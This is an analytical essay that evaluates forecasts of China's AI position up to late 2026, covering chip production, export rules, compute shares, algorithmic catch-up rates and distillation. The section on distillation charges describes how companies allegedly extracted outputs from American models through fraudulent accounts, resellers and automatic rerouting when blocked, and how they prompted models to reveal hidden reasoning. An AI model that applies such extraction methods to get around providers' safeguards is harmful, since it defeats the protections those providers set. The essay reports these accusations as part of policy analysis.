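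The pooling does not appear to have happened on schedule, though a secret programme remains possible. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware still described Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi as separate developers. Zhipu had reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips, which would be unlikely if the state were sharing out half the country's computing power among its best labs. Bettors had doubted this part of the scenario since at least February 2026, when Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* gave nationalisation of Chinese AI research a 9% chance.

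AI 2027's forecast of the lag was nevertheless close, even though the pooling that was supposed to produce it had not occurred. The scenario had China about six months behind in mid-2026, and the measured lag that July was roughly four to seven months. By the formula above, an American lab with five to ten times as much computing power should have been 16 to 23 months ahead without pooling. Chinese developers made up most of that difference in some other way, for example through efficiency or by learning from American models.

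In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that growth in computing power was mostly on pace and that quantitative progress as a whole was at about 65% of the scenario's speed. They graded only the predictions for 2025, so they did not assess the scenario's pooling of Chinese computing power in mid-2026. As of early October 2026, no title in the AI Futures Project's list of posts mentioned a grading of the 2026 predictions.

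Two of their corrections are relevant to China. They estimated, though they were very unsure, that no leading company had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. A lead in chips translates into months of progress only if the leader uses it for something its followers can't do, and larger training runs were the obvious candidate. They also found that the top American companies were zero to two months apart, whereas the scenario had put the others three to nine months behind the leader. A Chinese company six months behind the leader would have been level with some of its American rivals in the scenario, but behind all of the top ones in reality.

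### Huawei's output

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Huawei was reportedly aiming for 400,000, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch AI later estimated the number at 800,000, four times the department's maximum and twice Huawei's reported target.

Foreign parts were probably the main reason the Commerce Department's ceiling was too low. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 Huawei used a shell company to get around export controls and buy about $500 million of logic wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Chinese firms also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the last months of that year, before new controls took effect. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found TSMC dies and Korean memory. The ceiling may have been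 more accurate if the department was estimating only what Chinese factories could make by themselves, but it was a poor guide to how many chips Huawei would have.

SemiAnalysis looked at the parts separately, and its forecasts have held up better. In September 2025, its *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted that the stock of TSMC dies would run out within nine months and that SMIC would no longer be the bottleneck by the end of the year. By then, SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month, rising to 60,000 in 2026, while Ascends would need at most 20,000. Memory would be the limit instead. According to a published summary of the report, CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Without foreign memory, production would collapse to that level.

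Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, five or six times SemiAnalysis's figure. But only 240,000 of them use Chinese HBM, almost exactly what SemiAnalysis had expected. Huawei made up the difference with stockpiled and smuggled memory, and by designing a chip, the Ascend 950PR, that probably doesn't need HBM. SemiAnalysis was right about the bottleneck, but anyone who read its figure as a forecast of Huawei's total output would have been badly wrong, because they would have ignored the condition attached to it and Huawei's ability to redesign its products.

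Even the later figures are model estimates, since nobody outside Huawei can count the chips. To estimate how many 910Cs the stockpile could still support in 2026, Epoch AI assumed that Huawei had received 80% of the 13 million stacks and subtracted what earlier production had used. That left enough for 280,000 chips, or 410,000 if Huawei had received 90%. Epoch AI estimated smuggled memory by treating unusually high revenue at two distributors as sales to China, and it calls the result highly speculative. Its total for 2026 matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, which is some reassurance, though Huawei has reasons to exaggerate.

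### Converting Ascends into H100s

The newer Ascend 950 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, and the H100 does 1,979 trillion:

1,000 / 1,979 ≈ 0.51 H100 equivalents

The older 910C can't work directly with 8-bit numbers, so Epoch AI compares the two chips' speeds with 16-bit numbers. Its total for 2026 implies a value of 0.79. The new chip therefore counts for less than the old one. This is because Huawei gave it smaller dies, probably to reduce the share of dies lost to defects.

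| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100 equivalents per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 880,000 |

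Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million chips in 2026, averaging 3.9 H100 equivalents each. Huawei therefore makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but provides less than 4% as much computing power, or up to 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

Comparing chips in different number formats can produce a large error. Huawei's 950 reaches 2,000 trillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers, so an analyst who compared that with the H100's 8-bit speed would count each 950 as a full H100 and raise Huawei's total to the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s. Unit counts can also mislead when the mix of chips changes. Huawei's output nearly doubled in units from 2025 to 2026, but if every 2025 chip had been a 910C, the increase in computing power would have been only about 40%. The true increase was larger because some of the 2025 chips were an older, weaker model, but it was probably still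 smaller than the increase in units.

Pessimistic forecasts about Huawei also need this check. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. A hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100 equivalents, almost as much as Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. The claim is close to correct only if it counts just Huawei's chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which equal about 1/200 of Nvidia's output in 2026.

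The broader judgement that Huawei can't close the gap soon looks sound. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make at most 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, even if China's memory production grows 18-fold by the end of that year. In May 2025, Recorded Future judged that China's chip industry was unlikely to meet demand for AI chips, and the shortages Chinese developers describe suggest it was right.

### Forecasts that a new rule overturned

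Forecasts of chip imports go out of date sooner, because either government can change the rules suddenly. In April 2025, less than two weeks after AI 2027 came out, Nvidia disclosed that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with the existing rules. In July the US government said it would grant the licences.

In December 2025 President Trump went further and approved exports of the H200, with a 25% surcharge. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) put potential demand at $40 billion to $50 billion and called the H200 13 times as fast as the H20. The speed comparison appears to mix two measures. It sets 3,958 trillion operations a second for the H200 against 296 for the H20, but 3,958 is double the H200's ordinary 8-bit speed. Manufacturers quote the doubled speed for calculations that can skip half of the numbers. On the ordinary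 measure, the H200 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20.

The research firm TrendForce expected the H200 to stay in high demand among Chinese companies, provided that US rules and the Chinese authorities allowed it, I-Connect007 reported. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would provide about as much computing power as three million H100s, more than three times Huawei's output for the year.

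The condition about the Chinese authorities proved important. eWeek reported that by January Beijing had urged some companies to pause purchases and use domestic chips instead. US officials said in July 2026 that H200 exports had so far been minimal. Forecasters who had thought mainly about what Washington would permit had overlooked the Chinese government's influence on purchases.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, avoided this problem by publishing projections for different policies. It projected that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China if it banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and no chips were smuggled. The projected advantage was much smaller if the United States approved the B30A, a faster chip that Nvidia proposed for China. Such projections are harder to score than a single number, but they show how much the outcome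 depends on export policy, which models of chip production cannot predict.

In the autumn of 2026, after a scandal involving Nvidia and the data-centre company Megaspeed, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centres in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report that Zhipu then delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. The reports are consistent, since one would expect spare capacity if the rules had cut off Chinese customers, but they don't show how much computing power Zhipu lost or how long the delay will be. Dean had assumed that enforcement would stay poor, and rental and smuggling made up a third of his estimate for China. If the United States closed off both entirely, China's share would fall from 14% to 9%.

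### Each country's share

Published estimates, which don't all count the same thing, give the United States 70% to 75% of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) attributes the 70% and 15% figures to Epoch AI. It also cites RAND's judgement that the American advantage in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold.

| Source | What it counts | United States | China |
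|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | Ownership, end of 2024 | 82% | 9% (four largest companies) |
| Dean | Use, end of 2024 | – | 14% |
| AI Futures Project | Advanced AI chips, 2024 | 75% | 15% |
| Tao, citing Epoch AI | National share, 2025 | about 70% | about 15% |
| Epoch AI | Ownership by five US companies | over 70% | – |
| Institute for Progress | Location | roughly 75% | – |

If an American company owns a chip in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer, the chip counts as American by ownership, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use. The Institute for Progress figure is for chips in the United States, so it excludes chips that American companies run in other countries.

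Chinese statistics suggest a smaller share. Tao reports an official total of 788 EFLOPS (788 × 10¹⁸ operations a second with 16-bit numbers) for June 2025, and a projection of 1,037 by the end of that year from IDC, a market research firm. An H100 performs 989 trillion of these operations a second, so the projection equals about 1.05 million H100s. That is 5% of a world stock of 20 million, while a 15% share would be 3 million. The official total may leave out smuggled chips and would not normally include chips rented abroad, so 5% is probably too low.

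None of these estimates covers the end of 2026, but the production figures allow a rough one. Suppose that China started the year with 3 million H100 equivalents out of 20 million worldwide. Huawei's 880,000, scaled up to include other Chinese manufacturers, comes to 1.1 million. Adding this and Nvidia's 23 million would bring the world total to about 44 million and China's share to about 9%. To keep its starting share of 15%, China would have needed another 2.5 million from smuggling, legal imports and rental abroad, more than a tenth of Nvidia's production. If China started from IDC's lower figure, its share at the end of the year would be 5%.

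A reasonable range for China's share at the end of 2026 is therefore 5% to 15%, and about 10% seems most likely. The United States probably still has 70% to 75% or slightly more. AI 2027's forecast of 12% for China is within the range. Its forecast for the end of 2027 looks much harder to reach, because China would have to add about 7 million H100 equivalents in one year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 1 million in 2028 with Chinese HBM.

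### The largest errors

The Commerce Department's ceiling for 2025 was too low by a factor of four, the largest proportional error in the production forecasts. But the 600,000 chips it left out were worth at most about 470,000 H100 equivalents, or 2% of the world's stock. The decisions on H200 exports involved much larger quantities. Three million H200s would have added about 7 percentage points to China's share at the end of 2026, so a forecaster who counted on that volume would have misjudged China's total by far more than one who believed the Commerce Department.

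The assumption that Chinese developers would pool their computing power produced the largest error in forecasting how much a single developer would have, which is what limits a training run. AI 2027 gave its Chinese project almost half of China's 12% share of the world's computing power in mid-2026, or about 6% of the world total. DeepSeek had barely 1% when AI 2027 was written. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the best-equipped Chinese developer in 2026, and ByteDance or Alibaba may well have more than DeepSeek. But if the largest training effort in China still had around 1%, AI 2027 overestimated its share by a factor of about six, while getting the national share roughly right.

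## Which assumptions about Chinese developers failed, and which held?

The belief that Beijing would pool the country's chips was narrow enough to check. Forecasts of China's standing also depended on five broader assumptions, none of which has held up in its usual form. Four were that Chinese developers were years behind and would stay there, that fewer chips meant a proportionally longer lag, that Beijing would hold its developers back, and that they would work in secret. The fifth, held by other people, was that China was about to overtake the US. But chips were scarce in China, and Chinese developers did follow rather than lead, so many forecasters went wrong by concluding too much from true premises.

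### Years behind

In May 2023 Sam Altman warned the US Senate that regulation might slow American companies and let China move faster. Three specialists replied the next month in the *Foreign Affairs* article *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that China "trails years, not months, behind its international competitors" in language models (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023). Chinese researchers had told the specialists that the country's models were at least two or three years behind.

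They had good reasons to distrust the publicity around Chinese models. The press had admired WuDao 2.0, a Beijing model from 2021, for having ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, but the system combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count. Baidu, the search company, showed only prerecorded examples when it launched Ernie Bot. Seventeen of the 20 Chinese models whose chips the three could identify ran on Nvidia's. The three compared Chinese developers to a cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did.

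GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so a lag of two to three years would have put the first Chinese model at its level between March 2025 and March 2026. By Epoch AI's measure, one arrived in May 2024, 10 to 22 months earlier than the estimate implied. The estimate was probably too high even for the previous generation, since *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a 2023 interview in Asterisk, puts the Chinese lag on GPT-3 at one and a half to two years.

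Toner, Xiao and Ding mainly concluded that China was not about to surge ahead, so fear of China was a poor reason to leave American AI unregulated. That conclusion has held. The assumption that failed was that China would stay years behind. They did not say the lag would last, and they allowed that Chinese AI might "turn a corner". Some of their readers may have held the assumption more firmly than they did.

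A blunter version circulated among people worried about the risks of AI. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, collected examples. Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner, had said on a podcast about two years earlier that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". A user called Eva_B had written that China had neither the resources nor any interest in competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. The post argued that the errors were all in the same direction and that hardly anyone had admitted to them.

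The replies were mostly unfriendly, partly because of the author's tone, but several made substantial points:

- Leahy answered that only American companies were driving the race when he spoke, and that others had joined since. He compared himself to someone who said in 2006 that there was no recession and then heard about it in 2008.
- Another commenter reduced the old predictions to two premises, that China lacks computing power and that its Communist Party values stability and control. Both were still true, in this commenter's view, and China was "fast following", as everyone had expected.
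- A journalist whom the author had criticised noted that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 had not advanced the frontier of capability. He had never claimed that China wasn't racing towards AGI, only that a US commission had given no evidence that it was.
- A more sympathetic reader agreed that people had wrongly thought Chinese AI too far behind to matter, but did not accept the author's further claim that a Western pause would be pointless because China wouldn't follow.

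The premise about computing power was right. China had at most around 15% of the world's AI computing power, and its individual developers had far less than their American rivals. Fast following is also a fair description of what happened, but it doesn't make the older statements correct, because a competitor only months behind is an appreciable one. If everyone had expected this in 2023, somebody should have been forecasting a lag of months at the time, and the commenter offered no such forecast. Leahy's defence is better, because his remark can be read as a description of 2023. It was still wrong as a guide to the next two years, and people were using it to decide whether a slowdown in the West was safe.

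The idea of a permanent lag survived R1. In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, Guo and Xu (2026) argued that China "could fall permanently behind" if limits on computing power persisted and rival countries stopped sharing breakthroughs. Their main question was whether China's economy could sustain an industrial revolution, which benchmarks can't settle. Contrary to that forecast, the lag in frontier models has so far narrowed, from about eight months in December 2025, a month before they wrote, to between four and seven for most of 2026. American companies became more guarded during the year, however, so the conditions in the forecast may only be starting to apply.

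### A tenth of the chips

One assumption is that having less computing power makes a developer's lag proportionally longer. Taken literally, this implies that a developer with a tenth of the chips needs 30 months for a training run that takes its rival three. Few people state the assumption so plainly, but Guo and Xu called computing power arguably the most fundamental ingredient of AI and inferred from the American share of it that China would struggle to keep up. Some arguments for export controls rely on similar reasoning. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* criticises American policy for assuming that withholding chips can preserve a gap in capability.

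Chinese developers do have less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai together, according to Epoch AI. But a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power wouldn't need ten times as long to match its results, because it doesn't have to repeat the leader's work with the leader's old methods.

Followers can save computing power by copying what the leader has shown to be possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI doubts that copying favours followers very much, because leaders can read the followers' papers too.

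Open weights let a developer start with a finished model instead of training one from scratch. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University combined this approach with distillation, using Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight Alibaba model. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how the researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained Qwen on the resulting 10,750 examples. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction of distillation was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

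In older academic usage, distillation meant training a small model to match the probabilities that a large one assigns to each possible next word. Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't reveal all of those probabilities, so competitors train on the models' written answers, and on their reasoning too if it is available.

Distillation can have a large effect. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored 62.1% on the science test GPQA, compared with R1's own 71.5%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8%, so there is a limit to how much a small model can learn this way. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation multiplies a follower's effective computing power several times, but by less than ten.

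### How fast a tenfold deficit closes

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls every year. If it falls by a constant factor, and the follower's computing power stays the same, the calculation for AI 2027's lag also gives the time until the follower can match the leader's present model, with growth in efficiency in place of growth in computing power:

months = 12 × ln(deficit) / ln(yearly efficiency growth)

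With a tenfold deficit and threefold growth, the follower needs a third of the original compute after one year, a ninth after two, and a tenth soon after that:

12 × ln(10) / ln(3) ≈ 25 months

If efficiency grows sixteenfold a year, the wait is much shorter:

12 × ln(10) / ln(16) ≈ 10 months

This is why the lag grows less than proportionally with the deficit. At sixteenfold annual growth, a tenfold deficit takes 10 months to close and a twentyfold deficit takes 13.

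Researchers disagree widely about the rate of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that from 2012 to 2023 the compute needed for the first and longest stage of training fell about threefold each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects similar figures. These include threefold from Gundlach and colleagues, who looked at open models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, and Amodei's guess of about fourfold.

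The sixteenfold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which analyses models from 2023 to 2025. The paper distinguishes progress at the frontier from catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Catch-up progress may be faster because followers can distil existing models and know that the goal is attainable.

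The author used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and scores from the Artificial Analysis index to estimate how fast the minimum compute needed for each index level fell. For each level, the author fitted a line through only the models that set a new record for low compute. The median decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was 57-fold. After considering other evidence, the author expected a decline of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between twofold and 200-fold.

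| Estimate | Efficiency growth per year | Time to close a tenfold deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | about 3-fold | 25 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | about 3-fold | 25 months |
| Amodei | about 4-fold | 20 months |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, median | 16-fold | 10 months |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, author's expectation | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 9 months (5 to 40) |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, weighted average | 57-fold | 7 months |

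The high figures are uncertain. The yearly rates for single levels of the index ranged from 2.1-fold to almost 30,000-fold, which one critic in the comments took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The critic also suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had driven the result. When the author repeated the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16. The critic then withdrew that objection but kept others. Later models are also more likely to be tuned to benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some computation from training to use, where this method does not count it.

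The critic nevertheless thought threefold was too low, and forecast that by 29 September 2026 somebody would reach a score of 65 with about a thirteenth of the compute DeepSeek had used to get there a year earlier. Artificial Analysis has since changed how it calculates the score, so nobody can settle the forecast as written. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, a range that covers most of the dispute. Much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms, and different statistical assumptions can change some of the estimates almost tenfold.

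The worked example also leaves out several things that matter for China:

- It measures the time to reach a fixed level, and the leader doesn't wait. A follower that always needs ten months stays ten months behind.
- Followers buy chips too, which shortens the wait.
- A follower needs time to work out a new method and then to train with it. If the training run alone takes three months, it adds three months to the lag.
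- Some gains in efficiency grow with scale. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a research group at MIT, attributes most of the past decade's gains to innovations of this kind, which help a developer with many chips more than one with few.
- The faster estimates already include the benefits of distillation, so they may not apply if the leaders manage to block it.

Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023. With a tenfold deficit in computing power, a steady seven-month lag requires the follower's computing power and efficiency, multiplied together, to grow about 52-fold a year. If its computing power grew 3.4-fold a year, the rate that Dean assumed for the leading company in AI 2027, its efficiency would have to grow 15-fold, close to the median of the catch-up analysis. With a fivefold deficit and the same growth in computing power, less than fivefold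 growth in efficiency would be enough. Estimates of the real deficit run from about five to a hundred, so the observed lag rules out the proportional version but is not enough to determine which rate is right.

In April 2026 Epoch AI still considered computing power the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. It tentatively attributed China's roughly constant lag to a roughly constant deficit in computing power. Forecasters could reasonably expect a shortage of chips to keep China behind, but they were wrong to infer the size of the lag from the size of the shortage.

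### The distillation charges

If Chinese developers are catching up mostly through distillation, anyone forecasting their lag must also predict how well American companies will guard their models. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the agencies' claim that distillation is "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models.

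According to the agencies, DeepSeek had targeted Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024, Moonshot had taken millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT since mid-2025, and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. The companies allegedly used fraudulent accounts and resellers that hide who is asking, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. They also asked models to explain the reasoning behind answers already given, to recover steps that providers hide. The agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, but did not say that it directed them.

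American companies had been making similar accusations for months. In February 2026, according to the law and policy journal Just Security, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September Anthropic was reporting nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges. At the end of that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

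In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3 (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*). This is the charge that matters most for Moonshot's standing, and the company has denied it. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Several outside researchers also complained that the US government had shown no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

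After the September advisory, the companies said little. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, as The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'* (2026) reported, and accused Washington of double standards. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry also described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. That description is closer to a defence of the practice than to a denial that it took place.

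Chinese developers almost certainly distil American models, since some of the papers that Reuters reviewed describe it openly. How much this helps them is much less clear. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

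Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. That is less than 1% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3, but about 25 times what it takes to distil R1 into a smaller model, so it could have made a real difference to the last stages of training. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the developer Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large jumps come afterwards from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. It adds that Chinese companies could pay experts to write similar data, but that using models is far cheaper. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges the impact "very mixed", based on what Anthropic said the three companies had used Claude for.

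Many people expected distillation to be hard to stop. Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard* reported that view from Silicon Valley in January 2025, and Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted in May 2026 that Washington's plans would worry Chinese developers. The first evidence against these views appeared that November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Z.ai missed its planned release of GLM-5.5 partly because safeguards had become more effective. It says the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had started to distil models from Google and Meta instead. Moonshot's switch suggests that defences work less well when only some companies have them.

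SBS News (2026), in *우리는 끝났다* ("We are finished"), relays more detail from The Information. Chinese developers said that American models now give shallower answers to suspicious questions or pass them to a weaker model. Staff at Chinese companies thought it was now almost impossible to extract the best American models' full reasoning. An internal DeepSeek estimate put the lag at three to six months, rising to nine if American companies blocked distillation completely. Tom's Hardware's nine-month forecast from the same week probably comes from this estimate.

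DeepSeek's figures allow a rough check of the American official's claim. The lag after GPT-4 was 14 months. If it is now six months, it has shrunk by eight, and distillation accounts for three of those. If it is now three months, it has shrunk by 11, and distillation accounts for six. On these numbers, distillation explains a large share of the improvement, 38% to 55%, but other causes explain about half.

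All of this depends on a few anonymous sources. The defences also tightened at almost the same time as the rules on renting chips abroad, so a developer short of both chips and answers from American models can't easily say which shortage delayed a model. Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, may slip to mid-2027, but the person who gave that date was talking about the loss of overseas computing power. It will take a few more release dates to tell whether the defences have lengthened the lag.

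### Beijing as a brake

Toner, Xiao and Ding also expected the Chinese government to slow its own developers. In 2023 there was no reliable way to control what a language model would say, so a company afraid of the censors had to make its model less useful in general. One chief executive joked to Xiao that Chinese models couldn't even count to ten, because eight and nine might refer to the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Draft rules from that April would have required developers to verify the truth of their training data. Toner, Xiao and Ding thought the government's approach "could prove a real impediment to Chinese firms and researchers". Roach (2023), an economist, similarly argued that May that language models benefit from a free flow of ideas, which China's leaders don't allow.

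The assumption that censorship would hold back Chinese developers implied that their models would be overly cautious and that the lag behind US models would stay long. Instead, the lag fell from 14 months to about four between May 2024 and January 2025, with censorship still in place. Censorship had little effect on the abilities that forecasters measure. A model can refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests and still write good software, and the usual indices consist mostly of programming, mathematics and science. Being useless on Chinese politics would barely lower a model's score, so the assumption may hold better for chatbots' value as sources of information than for their capability.

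The state has pushed its developers forward in some respects. In January 2026 eight Chinese agencies published a policy package that supports training, fine-tuning and distilling models for industry, according to the Reuters review. Top leaders have called for faster development but also want to control the risks. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI could threaten the country's political and ideological security, The Korea Times reported in *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The government evidently holds both attitudes, and a forecaster who knew of only one would have misjudged it.

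Beijing does hinder Chinese developers, but not in the ways people predicted in 2023. After R1's success, some DeepSeek specialists had to hand over their passports and could not leave the country without official permission, and the authorities began to screen the company's potential investors, according to Afisha Daily's *Разработчикам DeepSeek закрыли выезд из Китая*, which cites The Information. The government also pressed companies to delay buying Nvidia's H200, which was probably a more direct obstacle. It took these measures to protect Chinese technology and replace foreign chips, so a forecaster who considered only censorship would have missed them.

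The LessWrong commenter who stressed stability and control meant more narrowly that the Party would not let China be the first to build an AI it couldn't control. This claim remains untested because no Chinese developer has been in a position to be first.

### Secret projects

The assumption that Chinese developers would work in secret failed. AI seemed to call for secrecy because governments compare it with the atomic bomb. AI 2027 gives its fictional Chinese developer a new site with "highly secure living and office spaces" for the researchers. A reply on LessWrong noted that people had been surprised to see openness from China instead of something like the Manhattan Project. If Chinese developers had worked in secret, outsiders would have had little to test, and estimates of their lag behind US developers would have depended on intelligence reports.

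Almost the reverse happened. DeepSeek published the weights of V3 and R1 along with detailed papers, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2. Baidu had been committed to closed models but released ERNIE 4.5 openly, citing DeepSeek's example, according to Epoch AI. Since then, outsiders have usually been able to inspect the best Chinese models more closely than the best American ones.

The shortage of chips helps to explain this openness. Moonshot struggled to serve its users after it launched K2 in July 2025 and admitted that the model was very slow. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* points out that with open weights, companies that have chips can run the model for everyone else. Forecasters who knew about the shortage could in principle have predicted the openness, but most had seen openness as a national strategy rather than a response to a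 company's limited capacity.

Chinese developers have been less consistently open in 2026. Alibaba had already kept Qwen3-Max closed, and in April Epoch AI saw further signs that the company was turning towards closed releases. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba's Qwen 4 is also closed, and the model seems to have been less well received by users. But the best Chinese model in late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was open-weight. American companies have also changed course. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but in 2026 Meta was preparing closed ones.

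Qwen 4 is a closed model, but Alibaba sells access to it, so anyone can test it, just as anyone can test GPT or Claude. The assumption of secrecy would gain support if Chinese developers began to hold back their best models for internal or government use, as American companies already do for months at a time. Chinese companies do say little about how many chips they have and where their training data comes from. Forecasters were right to expect secrecy on those subjects, and estimates of them are poor as a result.

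### About to overtake

Warnings that China would soon pull ahead predate ChatGPT. In 2018 Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Toner, Xiao and Ding quoted several more warnings in 2023 and compared them with the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials based policy on inflated estimates of Soviet strength.

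After R1 many people went further and described the overtaking as complete or nearly so:

- In mid-2025 the author of the LessWrong post wrote that China had "obviously caught up" and was "now in the lead". At that time the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index was still months behind.
- In October 2025 the *State of AI Report* predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake on a major leaderboard within a year, which came true only on a loose reading.
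- Asia Society wrote in 2026 that a gap of 12 to 14 months had narrowed to two or three. Kimi K2.6, the best Chinese model that April, was five to six months behind when it came out.
- In September 2026 The Korea Times relayed the view that China "appears to be erasing the U.S. lead" that year. Two months later the best Chinese model was 18 points behind on the Artificial Analysis index.

Only the *State of AI Report*'s prediction had an end date. The others described the present, and most were wrong when they appeared. Some warnings were also conditional. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Distillation Attacks Let China Nearly Match US AI Models* summarises a May 2026 paper's warning that Chinese labs could catch up with and even surpass American ones if the United States failed to act. Washington has since tightened its chip rules and threatened sanctions over distillation, so an American lead in the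 coming years would fit both the paper's argument and the view that China was never close to overtaking.

Chinese developers were more cautious. At a meeting in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang of Alibaba put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years below 20%, and called that "very optimistic", according to Liu in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. Spread evenly, 20% over that period is 4% to 7% a year. The forecasting crowds gave similar odds, a 2% to 6% chance of a Chinese model taking first place on Arena in the first half of 2026. Tang Jie of Z.ai thought the gap with the American leaders might be widening. Both men had reasons to sound modest, since claiming to have enough chips would not help their companies get more.

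Qian argues that this expectation persists partly because people mix model capability with other things, such as talent, electricity, data, sales, the use of open models and the spread of AI through the economy. They then take China's strength in any of these as a sign that it is about to win at everything. She finds three habits behind this: mistaking ambitions for achievements, resources for usable capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture.

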